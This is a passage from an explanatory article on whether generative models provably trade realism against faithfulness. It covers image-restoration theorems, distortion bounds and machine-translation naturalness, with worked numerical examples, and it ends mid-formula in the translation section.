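# Is there a provable tradeoff between plausibility and faithfulness in generative models?

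## What plausibility, faithfulness and a provable tradeoff mean

A generative model is a computer program that learns from many examples, such as texts or photographs, and then produces new ones. Users usually want its output to be plausible, meaning that it reads or looks like the real thing, and faithful, meaning that it agrees with whatever it ought to reflect. For image restoration, machine translation and some kinds of factual recall, researchers have proved that under certain conditions no model can be both fully plausible and fully faithful. It is much less clear whether any of those proofs apply to language models when they write summaries, answer questions or set out their reasoning step by step.

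Two examples show that an output can be plausible or faithful without being both. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three are plausible birthdays, but they are wrong, since his is in autumn. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, discuss translating the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". "My teacher is nice" is natural English, but it omits that the teacher is a woman, which the German ending conveys. "My female teacher is nice" keeps that fact but sounds odd.

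More knowledge would fix the first failure, since a model that had learned the date could be both fluent and right. (It could also have written "I don't know".) It would not fix the second, because the translator already has all the information in the German sentence. The question is which conflicts between plausibility and faithfulness provably hold for every possible model, and which ones a better model, or a different way of using a model, would remove.

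### Three meanings of "plausible"

Most of the theorems define plausibility statistically, as *realism*. A system is realistic if its outputs, taken together, look like a sample of real examples. Flamich and colleagues call a set of translations perfectly natural if no critic can reliably tell it from text originally written in the target language, and they stress that their theory defines naturalness only for a body of output, not for a single sentence. The real examples used for comparison form the reference distribution, which someone has to choose. Human translations, for instance, often carry traces of the source language, so Flamich and colleagues prefer to compare with text that isn't a translation.

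Suppose an archive holds scanned forms, each with one handwritten digit, either a 1 or a 7. Sixty percent of the forms have a 1 and forty percent have a 7. A list of possibilities and their shares, like this one, is a *probability distribution*. Damp has smudged half of the forms beyond reading, 1s and 7s alike, and a program must type out the digit from every scan.

A *conditional distribution* gives the probabilities of an unknown once something else is known. If the scan shows a legible 7, the original is certainly a 7. If it shows a smudge, the original is a 1 with probability 0.6 and a 7 with probability 0.4. When the known thing is evidence about the unknown, as it is here, statisticians call the conditional distribution the *posterior*. Suppose the program types "1" for every smudge, which is the best single guess. Averaging over all the scans gives the *marginal distribution* of its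 output, which is 80% 1s (30% from the legible 1s and 50% from the smudges). On the real forms, 60% of the digits are 1s. Realism depends only on how close those two marginals are, regardless of which digit came from which form.

A *divergence* measures how much two distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are the same. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of many, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two sets of probabilities. For the archive it is about 0.09 or 0.10, depending on which distribution's probabilities weight the average. The *total variation distance* (TV) is simpler. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes, here 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

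Total variation also has a direct meaning in terms of a judge. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, the paper on image restoration from which much of this theory descends, use the following test. A fair coin decides whether the judge sees a real item or a generated one, and the judge must name which it is. The best possible judge succeeds with probability

1/2 + TV/2.

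Any fixed strategy for the judge amounts to choosing a set *A* of items to call generated. If *G*(*A*) and *R*(*A*) are the probabilities that a generated item and a real item fall in that set, the success rate is ½*G*(*A*) + ½(1 − *R*(*A*)), which equals ½ + ½(*G*(*A*) − *R*(*A*)). The largest possible value of *G*(*A*) − *R*(*A*) is the total variation distance, so the best success rate is ½ plus half that distance. When the distance is zero, the judge can do no better than chance. In the archive, the best judge calls every 1 generated and every 7 real. This is right for 80% of the generated digits and 40% of the real ones, so 60% overall, as the formula predicts.

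This judge knows both distributions perfectly, which is a strong assumption. *What makes an image realistic?* (2024) points out that zero divergence corresponds to an observer with unlimited examples, while most real observers have one or a few. *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (2026) likewise starts from the fact that people judge images one at a time. In *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025), a critic scores how atypical each output is on its own. For example, an endless series of coin flips that came up 101010… would have the right share of heads, but nobody would believe it was random. Under this definition, realism in data compression is "essentially free". So a result proved for one definition of realism can fail for a closely related one.

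A second meaning of plausibility is *probability under a trained model*, which depends on how developers build the model. In pretraining, a language model learns the distribution of text in a very large corpus, typically by predicting each next word. The resulting base model assigns a probability to any piece of text. Developers then refine the base model in post-training, often to reduce false answers. One common method is to train it on people's ratings of its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing part of recent improvement to techniques applied after the initial training. This matters because a theorem about base models does not automatically cover the post-trained models that people use.

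Output can be highly probable without being realistic. If a model has learned the archive's 60–40 split exactly and scores digits by the logarithm of their probability, the real forms average −0.67. A program that types only 1s averages −0.51, which is a better score, even though its output is easy to tell from the real forms. The general reason, given by Flamich and colleagues, is that the average negative log-probability equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence plus the entropy (a measure of variety) of the system's output, so a system can improve its score just by producing less varied output. Length distorts the score too. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) point out in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* that a longer passage gets a lower probability than a shorter one even if both are perfectly idiomatic.

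The third meaning is *approval by a reader*. For explanations of a model's decisions, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans". Often another model is used in place of the human. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored explanations on clarity, sufficiency and four other aspects. Approval can be measured without a reference distribution. A system that gave every customer the same well-written reply might please each of them, even though a judge who saw a hundred of its replies would identify it immediately.

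### Four meanings of "faithful"

In image restoration, faithfulness means closeness to a hidden original. The program receives a blurred copy of a sharp photograph, and a distortion measure scores the distance between the restored picture and the sharp one. For the archive, the natural distortion measure is the share of wrong digits. The program that types "1" for every smudge gets 40% of the smudged half wrong, which is 20% of all forms.

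For a summary or an answer about a supplied text, faithfulness usually means support by the source document, while truth about the world is usually called factuality. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google began and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) likewise counts any inconsistency with the source as a failure of faithfulness, even if the output is true.

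Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, also consider whether a model's answer is consistent with its training data. In their example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and answers Tokyo. The answer is false, since Paris had held the Games by then, but it matches the training data, so they don't call it a hallucination. Others use the word for falsehoods in general, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) do in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* when they describe hallucinations as "confident, plausible falsehoods". The meaning of a theorem that hallucination is unavoidable therefore depends on which definition it uses.

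The last meaning applies when a model explains itself. An explanation is faithful in this sense if it *matches the model's own computation*, regardless of how good an argument it makes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* gives the example of a separate text generator that is trained on human-written explanations and attached to the model. Its output will sound convincing, but there is no guarantee that it has anything to do with how the model reached its decision. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes this property from both plausibility and usefulness to the reader. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, complain that many researchers confuse faithfulness to the user's input with faithfulness to the model's reasoning.

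One of the terms "plausibility" and "faithfulness" has three meanings and the other has four, which makes twelve possible pairs of meanings. Each result concerns one pair, sometimes in a special version.

| Result | "Plausible" | "Faithful" | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blau and Michaeli: theorem, image restoration | Realism | Closeness to a hidden original | Must a natural summary misstate its document? |
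| Flamich and colleagues: theorem, translation | Realism, against a chosen body of text | Closeness in meaning to a source or reference translation | Must a translation that readers like be less accurate? |
| Kalai and colleagues: theorem, base models | Model probabilities that agree with training frequencies (calibration) | Truth about the world | Must an answer drawn from a supplied text be wrong? |
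| *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*: measurement | Approval, with a model as the rater | Match with the model's computation | Is there any limit at all? |

The differences between the rows are real. If a program copies a sentence word for word from a document, the document supports that sentence. Theorems about blurred photographs don't rule this out, because the program can see the whole document.

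### What a tradeoff theorem has to show

A proof of a tradeoff must identify a combination of scores that no system can reach and state the premises under which this holds. The archive example is simple enough for a full proof. If the program types "1" for a smudge with probability *q* and "7" otherwise, its overall error rate is 0.30 − 0.10*q*, and the share of 1s in its output is 0.30 + 0.50*q*. At *q* = 1, the error reaches its minimum of 20%, and the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2. At *q* = 0.6, the program draws its answer from the posterior (*posterior sampling*), its output has exactly the 60–40 split of the real forms, and the error is 24%. Between these points, the error equals 0.24 − 0.2 × TV.

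The only other way to correct the mix is to mistype legible digits, which causes five times as much error for the same shift. So no program can combine 20% error with perfect realism, however much training data or computing power it has.

Blau and Michaeli describe the general case with a curve that gives the smallest divergence any system can attain at each permitted level of distortion. They prove that the curve never rises as the permitted distortion grows. This would be true even without a conflict, when the curve is flat at zero, because a looser limit never removes an option. Showing a conflict also requires proving that the curve starts above zero, and that proof depends on the premises.

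If the archive has no smudges, there is no conflict, because the program copies every digit with no errors and no divergence. The conflict also disappears if the smudges remain but the split is 50–50. Typing "1" for every smudge then gives 25% error, and so does tossing a coin, which also restores the right mix. Realism therefore adds no error, even though the information is still lost. At 51–49, a slight conflict returns. Blau and Michaeli allow for exceptions like the 50–50 split, and their theorem on the point concerns whether such exceptions persist under small changes in the probabilities.

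Results about factual recall also depend on their premises. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that repeats random passages from an error-free corpus. Because of these counterexamples, nobody can prove that every language model must state falsehoods. Their theorem needs an added condition on how closely the model fits the distribution of its training text.

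### Why a correlation is not a proof

Much of the evidence for tradeoffs is weaker, showing only that among existing outputs, the more accurate ones tend to be less fluent. Lim and colleagues give three German translations of "I issued you a refund of the book." Human annotators scored them 23.0, 24.3 and 25.0 out of 25 for accuracy, and 25.0, 24.7 and 23.0 out of 25 for fluency. The two rankings are exactly reversed, but these scores don't rule out a fourth translation that scores 25 on both.

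The same data show how easily a correlation can change sign. In a large set of rated machine translations, Lim and colleagues found a negative correlation between accuracy and fluency for most single source sentences but a positive one, 0.39, across the whole set, a reversal called Simpson's paradox. They also give a reason to expect a negative correlation when fluency is the probability of the translation and accuracy is the probability of the source given the translation. The product of the two is proportional to the probability of the translation given the source, which is nearly constant among good candidates, so when one factor goes up the other goes down. The argument is sound for choosing among good candidates, but it is informal, and one of the three source "sentences" plotted from their simulation showed no tradeoff.

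A positive correlation doesn't rule out a tradeoff either, because systems far from the limit can improve in both respects. Flamich and colleagues saw this in human ratings of the entries to WMT24, a 2024 translation competition, where accuracy and fluency rose together among the weaker systems but diverged among the best. For explanations, *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that efforts to make them more plausible may make them less faithful, while *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* found that the two rose together in a small sample of models. Neither paper settles whether a limit exists.

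Applying a theorem to a new task therefore requires checking that its premises hold there. Flamich and colleagues could not apply the result for images directly to translation, because a translation does not reconstruct a hidden original in the same language. They reworked the definitions and based their main argument on a new premise, that the standard of natural English must not depend on the source language. Without this premise, one could define the standard as the output of the most accurate system, which would remove the conflict by definition.

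## The image-restoration theorem: realism against accuracy when information is lost

Many different sharp photographs could have produced the same blurred copy. Blau and Michaeli asked how realistic a restored photograph can be at each level of accuracy, and their answer covers every possible restoration program. Here, plausibility means realism, and faithfulness means accuracy, or closeness to the hidden original.

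### The function P(D)

The original image *X* is drawn at random from the distribution of natural images. It is then degraded to an observation *Y*, for instance by adding noise or discarding pixels. The program receives *Y* and outputs an estimate *X̂*, possibly using random numbers as well. Its only information about *X* comes from *Y*.

Each program gets two scores, one for distortion and one for realism. Distortion is the average of Δ(*X*, *X̂*), where Δ can be any measure of difference that is never negative and equals zero for a perfect copy. A common choice is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between pixel values. The realism score is the divergence *d* between the distribution *p* of the originals and the distribution *p̂* of the estimates. A program that output photographs drawn at random from *p*, regardless of *Y*, would have perfect realism and very high distortion.

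Blau and Michaeli then define

*P*(*D*) = min *d*(*p*, *p̂*), over all programs with average distortion at most *D*.

Their Theorem 3 shows that this function never rises as *D* grows, and that it is convex (the line segment joining any two of its points never falls below it) whenever *d* is convex in its second argument. The Kullback–Leibler divergence and the total variation distance both meet this condition.

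The first half of the theorem, that the curve never rises, holds even where there is no conflict, so it doesn't establish a tradeoff by itself. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, add a third score, the error rate of a classifier that sorts the restored images into two categories. They conclude that no program can minimize all three scores at once, but their proof that the curve never rises uses only the fact that looser limits enlarge the set of permitted programs. If the degradation loses nothing and the classifier sorts the originals perfectly, a plain copy minimizes all three scores, and the curve still never rises.

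The best attainable curve is also convex, meaning that it never lies above the straight line between any two of its points. This is because a biased coin flip can decide, for each image, whether a program with low distortion or one with high realism restores it. The distortion of this mixture is the weighted average of the two programs' distortions, and its divergence is at most the weighted average of their divergences. If there is a conflict, the curve is therefore steepest at the accurate end, where a small further gain in accuracy requires giving up a lot of realism, and flattest at the realistic end, where a small further gain in realism requires giving up a lot of accuracy.

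### Why the most accurate estimates have the wrong statistics

Realism and accuracy conflict only if *P*(*D*) is above zero at the lowest attainable distortion. Blau and Michaeli introduce the point with an original that can only be −1, 0 or 1. The program receives it with standard normal noise added (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Let −1 and 1 each have probability 0.4, and let 0 have probability 0.2.

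The program with the lowest squared error outputs the *posterior mean*, which is the average of the three values weighted by their posterior probabilities. For an observation of 1, this is about 0.60. No original has that value, so a judge could identify practically every output as generated. A program could avoid fractions by always choosing the most probable value, but with these probabilities that value is never 0, so the program would output only −1s and 1s, while a fifth of the originals are 0s.

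Likewise, the posterior mean of a blurred photograph is an average of all the sharp photographs that could have produced it, so it is usually blurry. Choosing the most probable image fails in a different way. Blau and Michaeli added noise to small images, of which 10 in 11 showed handwritten digits and the rest were blank. Every digit image was different, so each had a probability of 1 in 59,400, while the blank image had a probability of 1 in 11. As the noise grew, the most probable image was more and more often the blank one.

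Minimizing a distortion measure can produce realistic output by itself in some cases. If the 0s are removed from the example above, so that −1 and 1 each have probability 0.5, choosing the more probable value is wrong about 16% of the time, but its outputs have exactly the right 50–50 split. That match is lost if 1s make up 60% of the originals, because they then make up about 61.6% of the best guesses. Blau and Michaeli therefore ask for a *stable* measure, one whose minimization still gives realistic output after any small change to the probabilities.

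Theorem 1 rules out such a measure if *Y* does not determine *X* and a single program has the lowest distortion. In the proof, the best program handles each observation separately, so its response to an observation depends only on the posterior for that observation. If the observations' frequencies change but every posterior stays the same, the best responses also stay the same, while the overall distributions of originals and estimates both shift. The two distributions can remain equal under all such changes only if the program's outputs for each observation follow the posterior itself, which is posterior sampling. But posterior sampling spreads its outputs over several values, and it can minimize distortion only if those values are all equally good. A program that always picked one of them would then do just as well, which contradicts the assumption that the best program is unique.

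Theorem 2 says that if several programs tie for the lowest distortion, at least one of them has unrealistic output. The archive with a 50–50 split has such a tie, so minimizing distortion there doesn't guarantee realism, even though the two don't conflict. Blau and Michaeli write that algorithms cannot be both very accurate and able to fool observers, whatever the measure of accuracy. Their theorems support the slightly weaker claim that when information is lost, perfect realism at the lowest distortion is at best a coincidence or one option among several.

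The theorem depends on three premises. The degradation must be *non-invertible*, meaning that some observations leave more than one possible original. The same measure of distortion must serve for more than one exact set of probabilities, which is reasonable when training a program to handle different noise levels. Realism must concern all the outputs together. A sharper observation can remove the conflict, but more training data cannot, because the programs in the proof may already use the exact posterior.

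### The price of perfect realism

By Theorem 4, perfect realism under squared error never requires more than twice the lowest attainable error. Posterior sampling meets this bound. Averaged over all observations, posterior samples have the same distribution as the originals, so realism is perfect. The squared error of any estimate is the sum of *D\**, the error of the posterior mean, and the average squared distance between the estimate and the posterior mean. A posterior sample scatters around the posterior mean exactly as the original does, so the second term is also *D\** and the total is 2*D\**.

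Often there is a cheaper way. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, treat the second part as a transport problem: what is the least movement that turns the distribution of posterior means into the distribution of originals? The *Wasserstein-2 distance* measures this. It pairs draws from the two distributions so that the average squared distance within pairs is as small as possible, and then takes the square root. Write *P\** for the distance between the originals and the posterior means. If *P* is the Wasserstein-2 distance that a program may have from perfect realism, the lowest attainable squared error is

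*D*(*P*) = *D\** + (max(*P\** − *P*, 0))².

The lowest mean squared error possible with perfect realism is therefore *D\** + *P\**². Pairing every original with its own posterior mean gives an average squared distance of *D\**, and the best pairing cannot have a larger one, so *P\**² is at most *D\**. The total is then at most 2*D\**, which is the factor-of-two ceiling.

For example, suppose the original is a single number, both it and the noise have standard normal distributions, and the program multiplies the observation by a constant *a*. The observation has variance 2, so the outputs have variance 2*a*². The mean squared error is (1 − *a*)² + *a*², where the first term comes from rescaling the original and the second from the remaining noise. The error is lowest at *a* = 1/2, but the outputs have the same variance as the original at *a* = 1/√2.

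| Program | Output for an observation *y* | Variance of outputs | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | *y*/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rescaling | *y*/√2, about 0.71*y* | 1 | 2 − √2, about 0.586 |
| Posterior sampling | Normal draw with mean *y*/2 and variance 1/2 | 1 | 1.0 |

The formula gives the same result. For two normal distributions with the same mean, the Wasserstein-2 distance is the difference between their standard deviations, so *P\** = 1 − √0.5, or about 0.293. Then *D*(0) = 0.5 + 0.293², or about 0.586. Perfect realism raises the error by 17% here, while posterior sampling raises it by 100%, which is much more than perfect realism requires.

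The extra error grows with the square of the fraction of the gap closed, so partial realism adds little error. Closing half of the gap raises the error by 0.021, a quarter of the full 0.086. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir also reach these intermediate points simply, by averaging the outputs of the most accurate program and the best perfectly realistic one.

Perfect realism adds more error as noise increases. With a noise variance of 3, the lowest error is 0.75 and the error with perfect realism is 1.0, a third higher. As the noise overwhelms the signal, the ratio of the second error to the first approaches two. Freirich and colleagues find that posterior sampling achieves perfect realism with the least error if the observation reveals some components of the image exactly and nothing about the others. They think most practical problems are not like this.

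### One question with two answers

The same conflict can arise with words when information is missing. Suppose a shop's help desk often receives the message "Please cancel my order" from customers with two open orders. Seventy percent of them mean the newer order and thirty percent the older one, and nothing in the message shows which. A program has to reply that it has canceled one or the other.

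If it always names the newer order, it is right 70% of the time, and the total variation distance between its replies and the orders that customers meant is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If it instead randomly names the newer order 70% of the time, the distance falls to zero. But it is then right only when its choice matches the customer's, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Between these two policies, each 0.1 reduction in total variation distance lowers accuracy by four percentage points.

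The factor of two also applies here. Matching the frequencies raises the error from 30% to 42%. In general, if the most likely answer has probability *m*, the lowest possible error is 1 − *m*. Sampling answers in proportion to their probabilities gives an error of at most 1 − *m*² = (1 − *m*)(1 + *m*), which is at most twice the lowest error.

Each reply sounds natural on its own, so the conflict appears only across many replies. The chance that ten real customers all mean the newer order is under 3%, but the more accurate program names the newer order all ten times. A judge who labeled every unanimous batch of ten as generated and all others as real would be right almost 99% of the time.

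A customer has no apparent reason to mind, since nobody benefits if the program cancels older orders at random just to keep the proportions right. For this use, the more accurate policy is better. The proportions would matter to someone who used the program to simulate customers, for example to predict how much stock the shop needs. If the program asked which order the customer meant, the answer would supply the missing information and remove the conflict. A proved tradeoff of this kind is a practical problem only for people who need both realism and accuracy.

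### When the judge also sees the input

In the numerical example, the solution of multiplying the observation by 0.71 counts as realistic only under a lenient definition of realism. It always turns an observation of 2 into 1.41, whereas the originals behind such observations scatter around 1 with a variance of 0.5. A judge who sees only the restored numbers will notice nothing wrong, but a judge who sees each observation next to its restored number can tell that the same observation always gives the same output.

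Leniency matters more when the restored image can show the wrong thing. In *Conditional Perceptual Quality Preserving Image Compression*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a program that compresses images of handwritten digits so heavily that a 3 may come back as a natural-looking 7. Overall realism is still perfect as long as the program outputs each digit as often as it occurs. They therefore compare real and restored images within groups, such as all images of a 3. Perfect realism within every group implies perfect realism overall, and they prove that this too requires at most twice the squared error.

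In their experiment, the compressed file also stored the digit itself, which takes little more than three bits. Averaged over file sizes, training for overall realism lowered digit-recognition accuracy by about 7 points compared with training only for low squared error. Storing the digit and training for realism within each group raised accuracy by about 31 points. But storing the digit without any training for realism already raised it by about 29, so nearly all of the improvement came from the extra information.

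The strictest version of the realism requirement compares real and restored images separately for every observation, so the outputs for each observation must follow the posterior exactly. Only posterior sampling does this, and its squared error is exactly twice the minimum. In the numerical example, the error is 1.0, compared with 0.586 under the weaker requirement.

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, prove a similar doubling for a different measure of unfaithfulness, the *entropy power* of the restoration error. Entropy power measures how unpredictable the error is, and equals the variance if the error is a single normally distributed number. The *inherent uncertainty* of a problem is the entropy power of the original once the observation is known, and reflects information that the degradation has destroyed.

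The proof uses the standard result that the entropy power of the difference between two independent quantities is at least the sum of their entropy powers. Given the observation, the original and the restored image are independent, so the entropy power of the error is at least the inherent uncertainty plus the entropy power of the restored image. A program that always gives the same output for the same observation adds nothing to this sum. A program with perfect realism given the input produces images that are exactly as unpredictable as the originals, so the entropy power of the error is at least twice the inherent uncertainty. For realism in between, Cohen and colleagues derive a lower bound that rises gradually from one to two times the inherent uncertainty.

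The result depends heavily on the judge seeing the input. In the numerical example, the inherent uncertainty is 0.5, and posterior sampling raises the entropy power of the error to 1.0, as the theorem requires. Multiplying the observation by 0.71 also gives perfect overall realism, but the output is then fixed once the observation is known, so the entropy power of the error stays at 0.5. By this measure, overall realism requires no loss of accuracy in this example.

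Cohen and colleagues describe the rise in uncertainty as a rise in hallucinations, by which they mean realistic-looking details that the original does not contain. This interpretation is less rigorous than the theorem, which limits how predictable a realistic program's errors can be. Predictability is related to the number of invented details but doesn't measure it. A program that invented the same false detail every time it received a certain blurred image would be hallucinating in their sense, but that detail would add nothing to the entropy power.

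The definition of realism also matters in compression, where the designers choose what information to discard. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) collects the known formulas. For a long series of standard normal numbers compressed to half a bit per number, these formulas give the same three values as the table above. The lowest squared error is 0.5 with no realism requirement. It rises to 0.586 if each restored number, taken alone, must have the right distribution, and to 1.0 if the whole series must have the right distribution and the compressing and decompressing programs share no random numbers. If the programs can share unlimited random numbers, the error for whole-series realism falls back to 0.586. So for the same loss of information, perfect realism can increase the error by 17% or by 100%.

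A similar conflict can appear even when there is no original image to recover. Image generators often use *guidance*, which strengthens the match between an image and a condition such as a caption. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) measures the improvement in this match by how much more confidently a classifier implicit in the generator recognizes the condition. It measures the loss of realism by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution of real images that fit the condition. Sampling from that distribution without guidance gives zero divergence, and the resulting images already fit the caption as well as real ones do. The tradeoff arises only when images are meant to fit the caption more strongly than real ones do.

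### Measurements on real photographs

Blau and Michaeli compared 16 programs for *super-resolution*, the task of enlarging a small photograph and filling in the missing detail. The programs enlarged photographs from a standard test set by a factor of four. Blau and Michaeli measured realism with NIQE, an automatic score of how far an image departs from the typical statistics of natural images. They measured distortion with six other scores, some based on comparing pixels and others on comparing structure or features extracted by a neural network.

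In all six plots, the corner for low distortion and high realism was empty. Near that corner, programs that scored better on one property scored worse on the other, while farther away the two could improve together. Blau and Michaeli found a weaker tradeoff for distortion measures that capture what an image shows. The most realistic programs had nearly √2 times the root-mean-square error of the most accurate ones, or nearly twice the mean squared error, which is close to the upper bound in Theorem 4.

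The empty corner is consistent with the theory, but it is much weaker evidence than the proof. The sixteen programs may all miss that corner only because nobody has yet built one that reaches it. NIQE also scores individual images and only approximates a divergence between distributions. The theorem implies that some region is unattainable, but it doesn't determine where the boundary of that region lies on such a plot.

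Freirich and colleagues estimated the edge for 12 super-resolution programs. In their formula, they used the most accurate program, EDSR, in place of the true posterior mean, and they measured realism on small patches of the images. No program fell below the estimated edge, though a program more accurate than EDSR would move it. They also averaged the pixels of EDSR's output with those of ESRGAN, a program built for realistic detail. With a weight of 12% on EDSR, the mixture had almost the same root-mean-square error as an existing program from the SRGAN family (18.15 against 18.09) and better realism. The existing program was evidently some way from the edge, so the tradeoff did not cause all of its shortcomings.

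Blau and Michaeli's experiment with noisy digits supports the same conclusion. They trained a *generative adversarial network*, in which one network restores images and another classifies images as restored or real. Its restorations were as accurate as those made by choosing the most probable image, and far more realistic. They were also almost as realistic as random pictures from the data set, with much less distortion.

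Cohen and colleagues later plotted a newer set of programs, including *diffusion models*, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. They also found an empty region, both for super-resolution and for filling in missing parts of images. But their realism scores did not take the input into account, and they used an upper bound in place of the entropy power, which is very hard to estimate for large images. The measurements are therefore consistent with their theorem but don't test it directly.

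The best balance between realism and accuracy depends on the use, so several groups have looked for ways to choose it after training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models*, do this with a single pretrained diffusion model. Their method first computes the most probable image as a stand-in for the posterior mean, then adds noise and removes it by approximate posterior sampling. Adding more noise makes the result more realistic but less accurate, and at the maximum the method becomes ordinary posterior sampling. The compression method in *Training-Free Rate-Distortion-Perception Traversal With Diffusion* (2026) instead adjusts a single parameter of the sampling process, and it achieves the best possible tradeoff for normally distributed data.

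In *Flow Map Denoisers*, Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026) train a model that can jump directly from one noise level to another, and they use the length of the jump to control the tradeoff. They prove that varying the length follows the optimal curve exactly if the data are normally distributed with the same variance in every direction. For photographs, they have only measurements. On pictures of animal faces with 90% of the pixels missing, moving from the shortest to the longest jump lowered the Fréchet inception distance, a common estimate of the divergence between restored and real images, from 13.49 to 9.11. The squared error rose by roughly half, which is again below the factor of two.

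When the missing pixels formed one large square, the longest jumps no longer steadily traded accuracy for realism. Zilberstein and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the gap, which leaves a connected region of the picture with no observed pixels.

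## The proof for machine translation

Flamich and colleagues had to redefine accuracy and realism to extend Blau and Michaeli's theorem to text, because a translation has no hidden original to recover.

### The accuracy-naturalness function

In Flamich and colleagues' framework, an accuracy measure compares a candidate translation with the source text, with a professional's translation (the *reference translation*), or with both. The penalty for inaccuracy must have a lower limit, and a candidate identical to the reference must reach it. This covers chrF, which counts the short strings of characters that the candidate shares with the reference, and Comet, a neural network trained on human ratings to score translations. Comet's scores depend on fluency as well as meaning, so "accuracy" here is not purely faithfulness. The framework includes such measures because many researchers hope that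 optimizing one good score will make translations both accurate and natural.

Naturalness is realism measured against a chosen body of text. Let *Q* be the distribution of everything a system outputs, and *R* the distribution of text in the target language. Naturalness is −*D*(*Q*, *R*), where *D* is a divergence, so zero is perfect and all other values are negative. The accuracy-naturalness function is then

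*A*(*N*) = the highest accuracy of any system whose naturalness is at least *N*.

By Theorem 3.1, *A*(*N*) never rises as *N* grows, and it is concave if *D* is convex in its first argument. The proof is the same as for images.

The German teacher example can illustrate the function with invented numbers. Suppose half the source sentences are "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" and half are "Mein Lehrer ist nett", said about a man. In ordinary English, 98% of such sentences have "my teacher", 1% have "my female teacher" and 1% have "my male teacher". A translation scores 1 for accuracy if it conveys the teacher's sex and 0.8 if it doesn't. A system that always states the sex scores 1, but its total variation distance (TV) from ordinary English is 0.98. A system that matches ordinary English can state the sex only 2% of the time, so it scores 0.804. Between these points, the best accuracy is 0.804 +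 0.2 × TV.

A more capable model could not remove this conflict, but translating a longer passage might. If the next sentence calls the teacher "she", the passage conveys her sex in ordinary English. Flamich and colleagues also mention Japanese honorifics, which mark the social relation between speakers. A completely accurate English version would have to state that relation, which would sound odd.

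### Why a conflict should exist at all

Theorem 3.1 would hold even if *A*(*N*) were flat, so Flamich and colleagues need a separate argument that accuracy and naturalness conflict. The most accurate system is perfectly natural only if its output distribution is exactly *R*. An evaluator could remove the conflict by choosing that distribution as *R*. For the teacher sentences, that would mean treating "my female teacher" and "my male teacher" as the only normal English.

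Flamich and colleagues rule this out by requiring that *R* not depend on the translation data, meaning the source texts and their human translations. Otherwise, they argue, what counts as natural English would depend on whether the source was German or Japanese, which is absurd. If *R* is independent of the data, the most accurate system could match it only by coincidence, which they call "exceedingly unlikely in practice".

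This requirement is reasonable as a rule about style, but a divergence between bodies of text also reflects differences in subject matter. Suppose an agency translates Japanese company reports into English, and *R* is English news. A judge could easily tell even flawless translations from the news because they are about Japanese companies. Under the theory, that difference makes the translations less natural, although no reader would think so. An evaluator could instead choose English company reports as *R*, and Flamich and colleagues do want the standard to suit the domain. But that choice takes the source texts into account to bring *R* closer to what a good translator would produce, so a match between the two is less of a coincidence.

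The argument also assumes that only one system is the most accurate. If the accuracy measure gives several translations of a sentence the same top score, many systems tie as the most accurate, and one of them might match *R*. The possibility of ties matters even more in tasks with many acceptable outputs, such as summarization.

Even where the argument succeeds, it doesn't show how large the conflict is. A mismatch in one sentence out of a million would be enough to establish one. Flamich and colleagues conjecture that the tradeoff is mild between close languages such as Spanish and Catalan and stronger between distant languages such as German and Japanese, but their theorem doesn't show this.

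An appendix drops the independence requirement and takes human translations as *R*. Theorem B.1 then adapts the main image theorem, replacing the blurred photograph with the source text and the original with the human translation. If the source text doesn't fully determine what a human translator would write, no accuracy measure can guarantee natural output at its optimum and keep doing so after every small change in the data. The missing information is the translator's choice of wording. A system that can't predict whether the translator wrote "begin" or "start" loses accuracy under a measure that requires the same word, even though either word would serve the reader equally well. Under a measure that accepts both words, the two choices tie, and ties allow output to be both accurate and natural, as they do for images.

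### Estimating the curve

Nobody can compute *A*(*N*) exactly, because it covers every possible translation system. Flamich and colleagues estimated it for English-to-German translation on the WMT24 test set. Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash generated 1,024 candidate translations of each source text. The researchers scored the candidates for accuracy with chrF and, separately, with Comet. They measured naturalness by *log-perplexity*, the average negative log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) under Gemma2, a small Google model.

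They then chose the candidate with the highest value of

accuracy − *β* × log-perplexity

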